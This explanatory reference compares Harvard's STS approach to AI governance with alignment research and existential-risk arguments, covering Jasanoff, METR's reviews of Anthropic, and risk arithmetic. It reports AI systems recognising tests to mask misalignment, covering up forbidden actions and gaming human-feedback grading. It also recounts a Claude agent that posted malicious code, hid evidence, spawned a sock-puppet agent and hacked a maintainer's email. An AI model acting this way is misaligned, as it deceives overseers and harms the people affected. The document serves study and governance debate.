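# The Harvard STS approach to AI compared with technical AI safety and existential-risk arguments

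## What the Harvard program asks about AI, and what AI safety researchers ask

Science and technology studies (STS) is the social study of how people make, trust and govern scientific knowledge and technologies. The Program on Science, Technology and Society at Harvard Kennedy School, which Sheila Jasanoff founded in 2002 and still directs, applies STS to public policy. Its members ask who defines the risks of a technology, who bears them and who may decide about it. AI safety researchers usually start from the AI system. Some work on alignment, which means making a system pursue the goals and respect the limits people intend for it. Others work on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The Harvard program has published little specifically on alignment or the far future, so most of what it offers on AI comes from ideas its members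 developed in work on chemicals, crops and genes.

### The program and its vocabulary

Jasanoff came to Harvard in 1998 from Cornell, where, according to Harvard Kennedy School, she had been founding chair of the STS department. She recalls in an interview (Pickersgill and Jasanoff 2018) that Harvard had no program in the field, so she had to think about "concocting" one. The program now hosts a small group of doctoral and postdoctoral fellows each year and holds a weekly seminar called the STS Circle, as well as public lectures on science and democracy. Since 2010 it has also run a secondary field, roughly a minor, for Harvard doctoral students. The fellows in Harvard Kennedy School's *Yearbook 2008-2010* studied DNA profiling, Japanese whaling and public engagement with nanotechnology, and one had edited the investigation report on the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. In its *Mission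 Statement* for the program, Harvard Kennedy School describes the special focus as the life sciences, "especially genetics, biotechnology, and the environment", and doesn't list AI.

Much of this work rests on co-production, the idea that knowledge about the world and ways of organising society shape each other. Jasanoff's studies of American advisory committees supply an example. To limit poisons in the air, a regulator may need to know what dose the "maximally exposed person" receives. No one can identify this person by observation alone, so a committee has to decide who counts. Its answer is partly a measurement and partly a decision about whom the law protects. Once in force, the definition also influences what scientists measure.

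A sociotechnical imaginary is a group's shared vision of a desirable future, attainable through science and technology and backed by institutions. Harvard Kennedy School lists a 2007 National Science Foundation grant under which Jasanoff compared such visions across countries. The belief that AI will soon do most scientific research, and that a nation must get there first, would count as an imaginary wherever governments fund it and plan around it. Calling a belief an imaginary doesn't imply that it is false, and STS scholars still ask who chose the vision even if it comes true.

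### Technologies of humility

The program's most usable tool for AI comes from Jasanoff's *Technologies of Humility* (2003), which predates the current AI industry. The paper begins with a series of disasters, including the Bhopal gas leak, Chernobyl, the loss of two space shuttles and mad cow disease. Jasanoff criticizes the predictive methods that governments use to reassure the public and keep industry moving, such as risk assessment, cost-benefit analysis and climate modelling. She calls these methods "technologies of hubris" and finds three faults in them.

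Analysts who use them concentrate on what they already know. They become overconfident and give more attention to well-defined, short-term risks than to vague, long-term ones. The analysis then looks complete because it is polished.

The methods also close off political argument. A person who cannot state an objection in the experts' terms has trouble getting it considered. And because the experts decide what counts as objective analysis and what counts as politics, outsiders cannot check those decisions.

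Finally, she complains that analysts absorb only the lessons that fit their starting assumptions. Toxicologists have refined their tests for years but still wrongly assume that people encounter one chemical at a time. The Bhopal plant, which killed thousands of people in India, was built to an American design. After the disaster, the chemical industry improved its internal accounting and its communication about risk, but it developed no new way to assess what happens when a company moves a dangerous process to a very different industrial culture.

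As a remedy, Jasanoff proposes "technologies of humility", ways of making decisions that allow for the limits of prediction. She builds them around four topics and asks a plain question about each.

Framing concerns what a technology is for and what problem it addresses. If the problem is framed too narrowly, the solution will be too narrow as well, as with the single-chemical tests. Someone convinced that violence is genetic may stop looking for social causes that a government could address. She writes that few governments have any systematic way to revise the first framing of an issue.

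Vulnerability concerns who will get hurt. Risk analysts sort people by physical and biological markers into groups such as "most susceptible". These groups leave out a person's history, home and social ties, which may decide how well they recover. Jasanoff wants people to help analyse their own vulnerability, partly because they know things about it that are not in the statistics.

The question of distribution is who benefits from a technology and who is harmed. Governments tend to leave this to ethics committees, which often come in at the end of the process to reassure the public. Jasanoff's evidence that institutions handle the question badly consists mostly of abandoned efforts to address it. European officials briefly considered a "fourth hurdle" for biotechnology, a test of its social and economic impact, but dropped it. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, which arguably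 had a duty to do similar work, closed in 1995. Jasanoff wants companies, experts and citizens to talk during research and development, while the design can still change.

The question about learning is how anyone can know which lesson to draw from a failure. The usual theory assumes that a correct lesson exists and that an institution either accepts it or doesn't. Jasanoff responds that the people in charge can see a failure quite differently from the people they exclude, so a society needs places to compare rival explanations before it settles on one.

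Jasanoff acknowledges that citizens may lack the expertise or money to take part, that consultation can come too late to matter, and that disclosure can make a dispute worse. But excluding them has drawbacks too. In 1998 a small company patented a way to make crop seeds sterile, so that farmers could not replant them, and a rumour spread that Monsanto would acquire the company. An activist group named the technique the "Terminator", campaigned worldwide and forced Monsanto to back down. Jasanoff sees the affair as technology assessment by the public, in the absence of an official process that worked.

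She offers the four questions as a complement to prediction and admits that they have "untested force". The essay gives no rule for cases where the answers conflict, for instance where the people most exposed to a technology also stand to gain most from it.

### What alignment researchers do, and how well it works

Alignment researchers ask a narrower question than the Harvard program does, and there are far more ways to show publicly that their answers are wrong. Their work falls roughly into training models, testing them and looking inside them. *Alignment*, the AI company Anthropic's page about its own team, gives the aim as models that are "helpful, honest, and harmless".

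The standard training method uses human feedback. People compare pairs of answers from a model and mark the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the first model until its answers score well with the second. This lets a computer optimise for a goal that people can state only vaguely. But the method rewards whatever raters approve of, and they sometimes approve of confidently stated false answers or miss shortcuts.

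So researchers test the result by putting the model in situations where it could lie, cheat or exceed its instructions, and counting how often it does. Such counts can mislead. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and measured a misalignment rate of 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers found the pattern of internal activity that went with this recognition and subtracted it while the model ran, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

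That repair came from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a newer interpretability tool, the natural language autoencoder, which consists of two language models. One turns a snapshot of the target model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, into a written description. The other tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, on the reasoning that a description must carry real information if the numbers can be recovered from it. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, researchers used the tool to find cases where the model registered that it was being tested but did not mention it. Training does not explicitly reward a description for being true, however,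 so the researchers had to confirm their findings by other methods.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that by late 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to fully explain how models work and towards research that can help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that the easiest check on models, reading the reasoning they write down before they answer, is becoming less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve far more than its predecessors without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Another reason is that failures now happen outside the laboratory. Lindsey lists cyber exploits against real people and systems, and attempts by models to cover up actions that their instructions ruled out. Tools that translate internal activity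 into text now support monitors that Anthropic runs on its products, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Three days before that update, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). An alignment researcher can welcome the pause on technical grounds. Someone asking Jasanoff's questions would notice instead that a company made such a large decision about its own products, and could presumably reverse it the same way.

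### The argument from extinction

*The case for reducing existential risks*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts survival ahead of every other goal because a civilisation that survives can still solve its other problems. For AI, the argument also requires that developers build systems that outperform people at most tasks, that training leaves such a system with unintended goals that tests miss, and that the system resists correction and people lose control for good. The incidents Lindsey describes are evidence for the middle step, since they show unintended behaviour and some concealment, but they do not establish the last one.

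Longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority because so many people may live in it, raises the stakes enormously. The best-known calculation comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, holds that on many theories of value even small reductions in existential risk have enormous expected value. The conservative version leaves out space settlement and digital minds. If a billion people at a time live on Earth for a billion years, and each lives a century, the total is

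10⁹ × 10⁹ ÷ 10² = 10¹⁶ lives.

Now suppose that some project cuts the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point. A percentage point is 10⁻², and a millionth of it is 10⁻⁸. The expected gain is

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives,

or a hundred million, from a change in probability far too small for anyone to measure.

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks sums like this inflate the value of the work. *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* starts with cumulative risk, since humanity has to survive every later century as well as this one. If the risk of extinction is 1% per century, humanity can expect to last about a hundred centuries, which at a billion lives per century comes to 10¹¹ lives. The same project is then worth about a thousand lives. A longtermist can reply that the risk will drop close to zero once the present dangers pass, but that is a forecast about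 ten million centuries. Jasanoff was writing about regulators, ten years before Bostrom's paper, but her complaint about overconfident prediction applies fairly strongly to this forecast.

People can worry about extinction without accepting longtermism, however. About eight billion people are alive now. If AI had a 1% chance of killing all of them, the expected toll would be 80 million, and a policy that cut the chance to 0.9% would save eight million lives in expectation. But the probabilities matter more when only living people count. Bostrom's 10⁻⁸ reduction in risk would then save 80 lives in expectation. Someone who sets the far future aside therefore needs evidence that the danger is substantial and that a policy would noticeably reduce it.

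Jasanoff's essay is closer to this worry than its vocabulary suggests. When she asks whether innovation has outrun control, she cites "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", in which the computer scientist Bill Joy warns that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could endanger the human species. Existential-risk researchers also object, as she does, that analysts neglect vague, long-term risks.

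### A hospital triage model

A smaller case separates the two sets of questions more cleanly. Suppose a hospital buys a model that takes the notes nurses write at the emergency desk and ranks the waiting patients by urgency. Someone who works on existential risk would probably pass over it, since no triage error can end humanity. An alignment researcher would test:

- whether the ranking follows medical urgency, or some stand-in that happened to go with urgency in the old records;
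- whether it stays accurate for patients unlike those in the records, as in an epidemic;
- whether the model behaves differently when the notes look like a test;
- whether the reasons it prints match what actually drives the ranking;
- whether a nurse can overrule it.

On framing, Jasanoff would ask why the hospital saw the order of the queue as the problem, when it might be a shortage of nurses. On vulnerability, she would ask which patients a mistake would harm most. A man who lives alone and speaks little English may be unable to tell anyone that he is getting worse, and his age and blood pressure will not show that. On distribution, she would ask whether the time the model saves goes to patients, the hospital's budget or the vendor. On learning, she would ask how the hospital can hear competing explanations when a patient dies in the queue. The vendor may blame a data error, the nurses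 may blame short staffing on the night shift, and the family may say that nobody listened to them.

Both lists of questions would lead someone to compare error rates between groups of patients, although the alignment researcher needs somebody to say which groups matter.

The model could pass every test and rank patients exactly as the hospital intended, and the hospital could still use it to justify removing two nurses from the night shift, so that everyone waits longer. Alignment tests would not catch this, because the system would be doing what its owner wanted. Alternatively, the hospital could spend a year in meetings with patients and staff, agree on the model's purpose, protect the night shift and set up a complaints board. But the model might have learned to treat a certain senior doctor's initials in the notes as a sign of urgency, because that doctor used to see the worst cases.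 It would rank patients well until the doctor retired. Nobody could discover this by talking in those meetings, because finding it would require taking the initials out of the notes and running the model again.

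## Martin Rees at Harvard in 2014: who should assess catastrophic risks

Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society has taken up human extinction directly at least once, when it hosted a lecture on 6 November 2014 by Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal and a co-founder of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Its event page, *Catastrophic Risks* (2014), lists Jasanoff as moderator and a panel of four Harvard professors, none of whom was an AI researcher: a historian, a medical researcher, a political scientist and the head of the university's environment centre.

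Rees argued that humans have survived storms, earthquakes and plagues for millennia, which is decent evidence that nature won't wipe them out soon. Biotechnology, advanced AI and geoengineering have no such record, so past survival gives no reassurance about them. He concluded that society needs more expertise to work out which long-term threats are credible and which "will stay science fiction", as well as guidelines that strike an "optimal balance" between precaution and using the technology.

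In *Panel Takes on Threats to Humanity*, a report on the evening for the student newspaper, Vasquez (2014) quotes Rees as saying that we "should care as much about those in the 22nd century and beyond" as about people alive now. This is a weaker claim than longtermism, because he gives future people equal weight but makes no claim about their number. A baby born on the day of the lecture would turn 87 in 2101, so some of the people Rees had in mind were already alive.

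The political scientist Jennifer Hochschild answered that scientific and technological advances had become a partisan matter. Politicians need votes, she said, so for them "the right policy is the one that gets 50 percent plus one". CSER's *Martin Rees speaks on Existential Risks at the Kennedy School of Government* (2014) also credits her with the complaint that politicians put the immediate and local ahead of the distant and global, which Vasquez attributes to Rees. Whoever made it, the complaint is a problem for Rees's proposal, because a better list of credible threats doesn't win anyone an election. It is also a problem for people who would rather ask the public, since the same voters would be answering.

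The part of the lecture closest to Jasanoff's concerns was about nuclear weapons. In an excerpt that CSER published, Rees recalls that Kennedy reportedly put the odds of disaster in the Cuban missile crisis "between one in three and evens". He wonders what odds most European citizens would have accepted if anyone had asked for their informed consent. Rees would have refused a risk as low as one in six of a war that killed hundreds of millions, even if the alternative was certain Soviet dominance of Western Europe. Someone else might have accepted that risk. Experts could have improved the estimate of one in six, but they couldn't have told Europeans how bad Soviet rule would have to be to justify the risk.

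### What the experts decide before they calculate

Neither account of the evening includes what Jasanoff said, so her answer to Rees has to be inferred from her other work. Her essay on humility suggests that she would ask who chose the threats on the list. Before anyone can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, somebody must decide what counts as one. Suppose a panel counts only events that kill a billion people by 2050 and arrives at 1%. If it also counted a permanent dictatorship that relies on AI surveillance, it might arrive at 4%, even though the world would be no more dangerous. A minister who sees only the final figure can't tell that the panel made this choice, and so can't dispute it.

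Some physicists have made a similar complaint. Around 2000, scientists assessed whether a new particle collider could set off a process that would destroy the Earth. Kent (2000), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, objected that the managers of such machines chose which scientists to consult, and that those scientists applied their own "personal risk criteria" to decide how much risk was acceptable. These criteria might differ from those of the public, or even of experts in risk analysis.

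Researchers on existential risk have also found fault with expert probabilities, for a more technical reason. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates the probability of a disaster is really giving its probability on the assumption that the calculation is sound. Write X for the disaster and A for the event that the argument is sound. Then

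P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a physicist calculates a risk of one in a billion, but there is one chance in a thousand that the argument contains a serious mistake, in which case the risk would be one in ten thousand. The possibility of error then contributes a risk of 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the physicist's figure and almost all of the total. The physicist can't derive the one in ten thousand from the theory, because that number applies only if the theory or the calculation is wrong. Someone has to estimate it using judgement, and STS scholars would want to know who makes that estimate.

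Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) go further in *AI going rogue?*, a review of the literature on existential risk from AI. They conclude that the speculative side of this literature gets in the way of regulating the harms AI does now. They want less attention to the worst conceivable outcome and more to how people embed AI in institutions, since any future with AI has to start from there. That is good advice for a hospital or a welfare office, but it is riskier when applied to a danger without precedent, which Rees had come to discuss. Still, a model can only attack outside computers if somebody has connected it to them, so how companies deploy their models matters for extinction risk too.

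Experts are still needed, because a citizens' panel could not have worked out whether the collider was safe. Jasanoff accepts this in an interview with Farrar (2026), *What Makes a Fact, According to a Harvard Social Scientist*. She says the public may accept the discovery of a new subatomic particle if it satisfies a tightly knit group of scientists, but may want more lay involvement, longer deliberation and more transparency for infectious disease. A collider that might destroy the planet resembles both cases, as does an advanced AI model, because only specialists can examine it properly and everyone would suffer from their mistakes.

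### A close community

If the public has to rely on specialists, it matters who they are. In *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, published in the internet-studies journal *First Monday*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) looked at four places where people in AI safety produce and spread their ideas: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that people interested in longtermism, existential risk and effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge.

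The study opens with an imaginary student who joins a campus club, reads *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's book on the dangers of AI, and takes a job building language models. In the evenings the student reads safety papers on the forums that prompted the career choice. At each step the community supplies both the reasons for caring about AI risk and the evidence about how large it is. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried helped by paying for many of the community's projects through a fund that dissolved when his exchange went bankrupt. The community continued without him, and within a year policy-makers in America and Europe were turning to it for solutions.

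This is good evidence that the community is close-knit, but much weaker evidence that it is wrong, and Ahmed and colleagues don't claim that it is. Particle physicists also read the same papers and hire each other's students. The study deliberately leaves out rival groups, including the AI ethics researchers who work on present-day harms, so it can't show whether AI safety is more closed than neighbouring fields. Some of the community's warnings have also held up. By 2026 Anthropic was reporting that its models had tried to cover up forbidden actions. The better reason for concern is that members who share forums, funders and premises may also share blind spots that nobody in the group is well placed to notice.

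A similar critique came from inside existential-risk research, from Carla Zoe Cremer of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp of CSER, the centre Rees had co-founded. Their 2021 paper, *Democratising Risk*, calls the study of global catastrophes vital but argues that existing approaches are not fit for purpose and might even increase harm. Their main target is what they call the "techno-utopian approach". In a 2024 version of the paper, they object that this approach defines existential risk by the loss of very large quantities of value instead of by human extinction. By that definition, people could live contentedly on Earth for a million years and still have suffered an existential catastrophe, because they never settled space or improved on human biology. Cremer and Kemp say the approach doesn't represent most people's values, which they think is especially awkward for a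 field that talks about humanity as a whole.

*Democratising Risk*, by Cremer and Kemp, recommends a wider range of methods and deliberative democratic processes. According to Cremer and Kemp, Open Philanthropy had given $196 million by December 2021 for work on potential risks from AI, though not all of it concerned existential risk. In a forum post announcing the paper, Cremer writes that the two of them lost friends, collaborators and mentors in arguments over whether to publish it and whether funders would turn against them and their institutions. This is one author's account of one paper, and the paper was published. But if early-career researchers expect to lose grants for criticising the field, others in the field will hear less criticism than they should.

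Defenders can reply that every field attracts people who care unusually strongly about its subject. They can add that longtermists are rare in health ministries and development banks, so it does little harm if they cluster in the one field devoted to the far future, and that an unrepresentative group can still be correct. This argument is reasonable while the group only writes papers, but it is weaker once governments take the group's advice, because the results then affect people who never accepted its premises.

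### Speaking for people who do not exist yet

Rees could at least imagine asking Europeans what odds they would accept, which is impossible with the people of the year 3000. When a longtermist argues on behalf of those people for spending money on AI safety, they can't object or vote the longtermist out, as voters can with a politician who claims to speak for them.

But future people have no vote in any other process either. Parliaments and citizens' assemblies consist only of people alive today, however their members are chosen. If nobody may speak for future people without a mandate from them, their interests count for nothing, and few critics of longtermism want that. So someone has to speak for them, but it doesn't follow that a small group with a few wealthy donors should do it alone, or that it knows what future people would want.

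How much this matters depends on the claim. Almost anyone born in the year 3000 would prefer not to inherit a poisoned planet, and nobody needs special authority to say so. It is far less obvious that they would want their ancestors to have prioritized digital minds or space settlement. *Philosophy Against the Present*, an essay critical of longtermism, makes a similar distinction. It objects to particular ideas of humanity's "potential", but not to long-term thinking itself. People who will never exist if humanity dies out raise a further difficulty, because philosophers disagree about whether failing to bring a person into existence wrongs that person.

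The other common objection is that Rees's modest-sounding principle of equal care, combined with Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives, makes the claims of the living almost disappear. Suppose a government can either save a million living people for certain or fund a project that lowers the risk of extinction by one in a billion. By Bostrom's arithmetic, the project is worth ten times as much as saving the million people, but only a tenth as much if the true reduction is one in a hundred billion. No one can measure either probability, so whoever supplies the number effectively makes the decision. STS scholars have complained about this for decades in disputes over chemicals and reactors, where the numbers were smaller.

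A longtermist could reply that ignoring the numbers is worse, since it would treat the loss of a village and the loss of a continent alike. A more useful reply is that the case for worrying about AI no longer depends on such tiny probabilities. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) expects that people may share the world with AI agents smarter than any human within a couple of years, and that humanity may not survive it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, warned in November 2026 of a high risk of AI takeover within three years. If they are right, objections to longtermism don't apply to this argument, but objections to expert-centred assessment still do, because the public has to decide whether to believe these forecasts and the best evidence is inside the companies.

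### Seven questions for an outside review

In August 2026 Anthropic published its *Risk Report*, which assesses the danger from its own models, including the possibility that a misaligned model does catastrophic harm. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment running through a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage. It acknowledges as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026) notes that Anthropic had raised its rating of this misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

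METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they came to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

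In her interview with Farrar, Jasanoff lists seven questions people can use to decide how far to leave a matter to experts. This reference applies them to METR below, which Jasanoff does not do herself.

1. Who posed the questions for the experts? Anthropic did. It wrote the report, chose the threats and limited them to catastrophes. The reviewers were checking whether its argument held up, which is a different job from asking how much risk the public would accept.
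2. Who claims expert knowledge? Three METR researchers do, and so do Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic's report even includes a review of the risk assessment by its model Claude. The human experts come from a small pool: Benton wrote in September of leaving Anthropic's safety team to join METR.
3. Based on what authority? METR has technical skill and a record of such work, including METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It has no legal power. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, complains that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has over it.
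4. Using what evidence? The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. The company under review therefore supplied all the evidence. Outsiders had less, because they couldn't see the examples that lowered METR's opinion of the monitoring.
5. Subject to what oversight or criticism? Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that it redacted nothing and that its feedback changed none of their conclusions. As for METR's own independence, SE Gyges quotes its admission that some staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside.
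6. With what openings for opposing views? METR published its disagreement, and bloggers have criticised both organisations freely. But a critic who doubts METR's judgement of the monitoring can't check it without the missing examples.
7. With what mechanism for settling disagreements? The review created none. METR considers Anthropic's methods inadequate, and Anthropic may go on using them.

The answers to the first and last questions are the most troubling, since the company both set the terms and kept the final decision. The review still helped the public by showing that an apparently reassuring conclusion rested on weak methods, which most readers of a 186-page report would have struggled to establish for themselves. The seven questions can't show whether METR was right about the risk, because conflicts of interest don't necessarily make a reviewer wrong, and even a fully independent reviewer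 might miss a hidden capability.

Reviewers have since been given more access, but they can publish less of their evidence. In mid-October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to that of employees. The company says it can't publish everything, because some information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. In November the team produced METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The October reviewers had seen little, but they could publish their whole review.

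Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the details could speed up other AI developers. Someone worried about extinction may find this convincing, because faster competitors could make everyone less safe. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered. But METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material.

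Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, explains why this matters more for AI than for a company's accounts. An auditor can apply settled standards, but nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Researchers would have to develop one by arguing over evidence in the open. A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), shows a real disagreement of this kind. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

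## The 2023 Conference on AI and Democracy: extinction warnings and democratic control

Two short documents brought warnings that AI could end humanity to a wide audience in the spring of 2023. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, which no major lab did. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that lists the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement.

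Part of the pause letter resembles the Harvard program's arguments. Its signatories asked whether people should automate away all the jobs or risk losing control of civilisation, and they said that "unelected tech leaders" must not make such decisions. But they wanted the labs and independent experts to spend the six-month pause writing shared safety protocols, which other outside experts would audit. They also wanted governments to set up regulators, and to step in if the labs refused to pause. The plan gave ordinary citizens no particular role, although the institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence made public support a condition for developing it.

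### A "people's movement"

Six days after the date on the letter, Bill de Blasio, a former mayor of New York, gave a lecture at the Harvard STS Program titled "AI for Cities or Cities for AI: Who Should Decide?" According to the program's *2023 Newsletter* (2023), he rejected the ideas that citizens can't make political decisions about AI and that a race with China should end the debate. He then helped Jasanoff and two of her students organise a three-day conference, which opened on 30 November and drew about 300 people.

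In their abstract for the Harvard STS Program's *Conference on AI & Democracy* (2023), the organisers complained that industry leaders dominated the public conversation and treated regulation as "mostly a matter for technical experts". They called for a "people's movement" to bring AI development under democratic control. They also expressed some alarm about AI themselves, hoping the conference would help people to "control AI before it controls us".

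The panel on labour shows what they had in mind. The featured speakers were the presidents of the Teamsters and of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, and John Lopez of the Writers Guild of America responded. Lopez told The Harvard Crimson that AI had great potential for good and "massive, massive potential for harm", and he offered that year's writers' strike as an example of regulation from the grassroots. It is a good example because the writers won a contract under which studios can't make them use AI, without first having to settle how intelligent language models are. But they won because the studios needed scripts, and most of the people whom an AI catastrophe would harm have nothing that an AI company needs as badly.

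Brando Benifei, who co-led the European Parliament's work on the EU's AI Act, spoke on the regulation panel a week before negotiators reached a deal on the act. Later that day Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, described his bill with Senator Ed Markey to stop AI from launching a nuclear weapon by itself. Lieu had signed the extinction statement in May, as had the security expert Bruce Schneier, who spoke on a panel that Jasanoff moderated. Schneier (2023) explained in a blog post, *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, that he didn't believe AI could cause human extinction. He had read the statement as comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which are serious but wouldn't kill everyone. The people warning of extinction and those calling for democratic control therefore overlapped more than their slogans suggested, partly because people who interpreted the statement differently could still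 sign it.

Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, was on the schedule for the last morning. The organisers put him under "Social Movements and NGOs", beside Jody Williams, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for campaigning against landmines, David Hogg, who campaigns for gun control, and Lisbeth Gronlund, formerly of the Union of Concerned Scientists. They evidently saw a group known for extinction warnings as a possible part of their movement, but this doesn't show that they and Tegmark agreed on the danger or the remedy. In 2017 his institute had drawn up principles for AI at an invitation-only conference in Asilomar, California, which is much closer to the expert-led approach that the organisers were attacking. The Harvard conference ended with participants writing in small groups, and its debates contributed to a draft statement on governing AI that the program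 opened to public comment.

### Brakes, accelerators and dashboards

Jasanoff discussed warnings of extinction in April 2024, on a university podcast with the computer scientist Martin Wattenberg and the statistician Susan Murphy. In the transcript, the Harvard Gazette's *Is AI friend or foe?*, she says that after decades of studying risk she is struck by "how inexplicit this idea of threat is". She says people link AI with extinction but explain very little about how one would lead to the other. She asks whether they imagine AI seizing nuclear arsenals or people losing the capacity to think for themselves. It troubles her that the promises made for AI are much more specific than the threats.

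Wattenberg replied with the example of early steam engines, which sometimes blew up. People worried about the explosions, but much of the damage from the industrial revolution would have been hard to foresee, such as working conditions in factories and, much later, the thinning ozone layer. He wanted researchers to watch AI very closely and gather information. Jasanoff agreed and asked whose job that would be, because societies chronically fail to pay for monitoring. "Brakes are not as exciting as accelerators," she said. Americans began investing in waste management long after they had invested in production, and the problem became plain only after the contamination around nuclear weapons plants.

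Wattenberg, an interpretability researcher, said that a safe driver needs more than two pedals, including a clear view, a speedometer, a check-engine light and an airbag. He described his research on what happens inside neural networks as work on instruments of this kind. On this point, he and the director of the Harvard program want much the same thing. The remaining question is who gets access to the findings, since a company like Anthropic decides which ones outsiders see.

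They disagreed more over ethics teaching. Wattenberg and Murphy praised a Harvard scheme that adds philosophy modules to computer science courses. Jasanoff recalled a meeting about nanotechnology at which a sceptic asked whether anyone knew of a case in which bioethicists had told researchers to stop, and nobody answered. Britain's ban on growing human embryos in the laboratory beyond 14 days is one such case, since it came from a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock. But Jasanoff's stronger argument doesn't depend on the anecdote. She objects to starting with what a technology can do and then looking for ethical problems, instead of first asking what a good society needs.

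Murphy, for example, designs algorithms that nudge patients towards healthier behaviour, and she tries to keep them from overburdening people who are already struggling. Jasanoff admired this work and asked whether, if the problem is obesity, anyone should also discuss "how Lunchables get into the lunchbox". Even an algorithm perfectly aligned with the patient's interests could leave that question unaddressed.

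### How specific the threat has become

Jasanoff's complaint was fair to most media coverage in 2024, but less fair to the specialists. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had already divided the danger into six steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), with a probability for each step on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened. By 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands its own situation (65%).
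2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy it (80%).
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive (40%).
4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause great damage, say over a trillion dollars' worth (65%).
5. This continues until AI has permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. The result is an existential catastrophe (95%).

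Multiplying the six gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05,

or about one in twenty. The numbers are guesses, but they are guesses that a reader can dispute one at a time. In 2024 there was little evidence from real systems about the third and fourth.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent training with human feedback and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, gave three public lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Christiano and his host, Geoffrey Hinton, argued that models trained with human feedback learn to game the grading as they become more complex. Christiano's example was a Claude agent tested by the UK's AI Security Institute. To complete its task, the agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent hid evidence of its actions, created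 a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the request, and hacked the maintainer's email.

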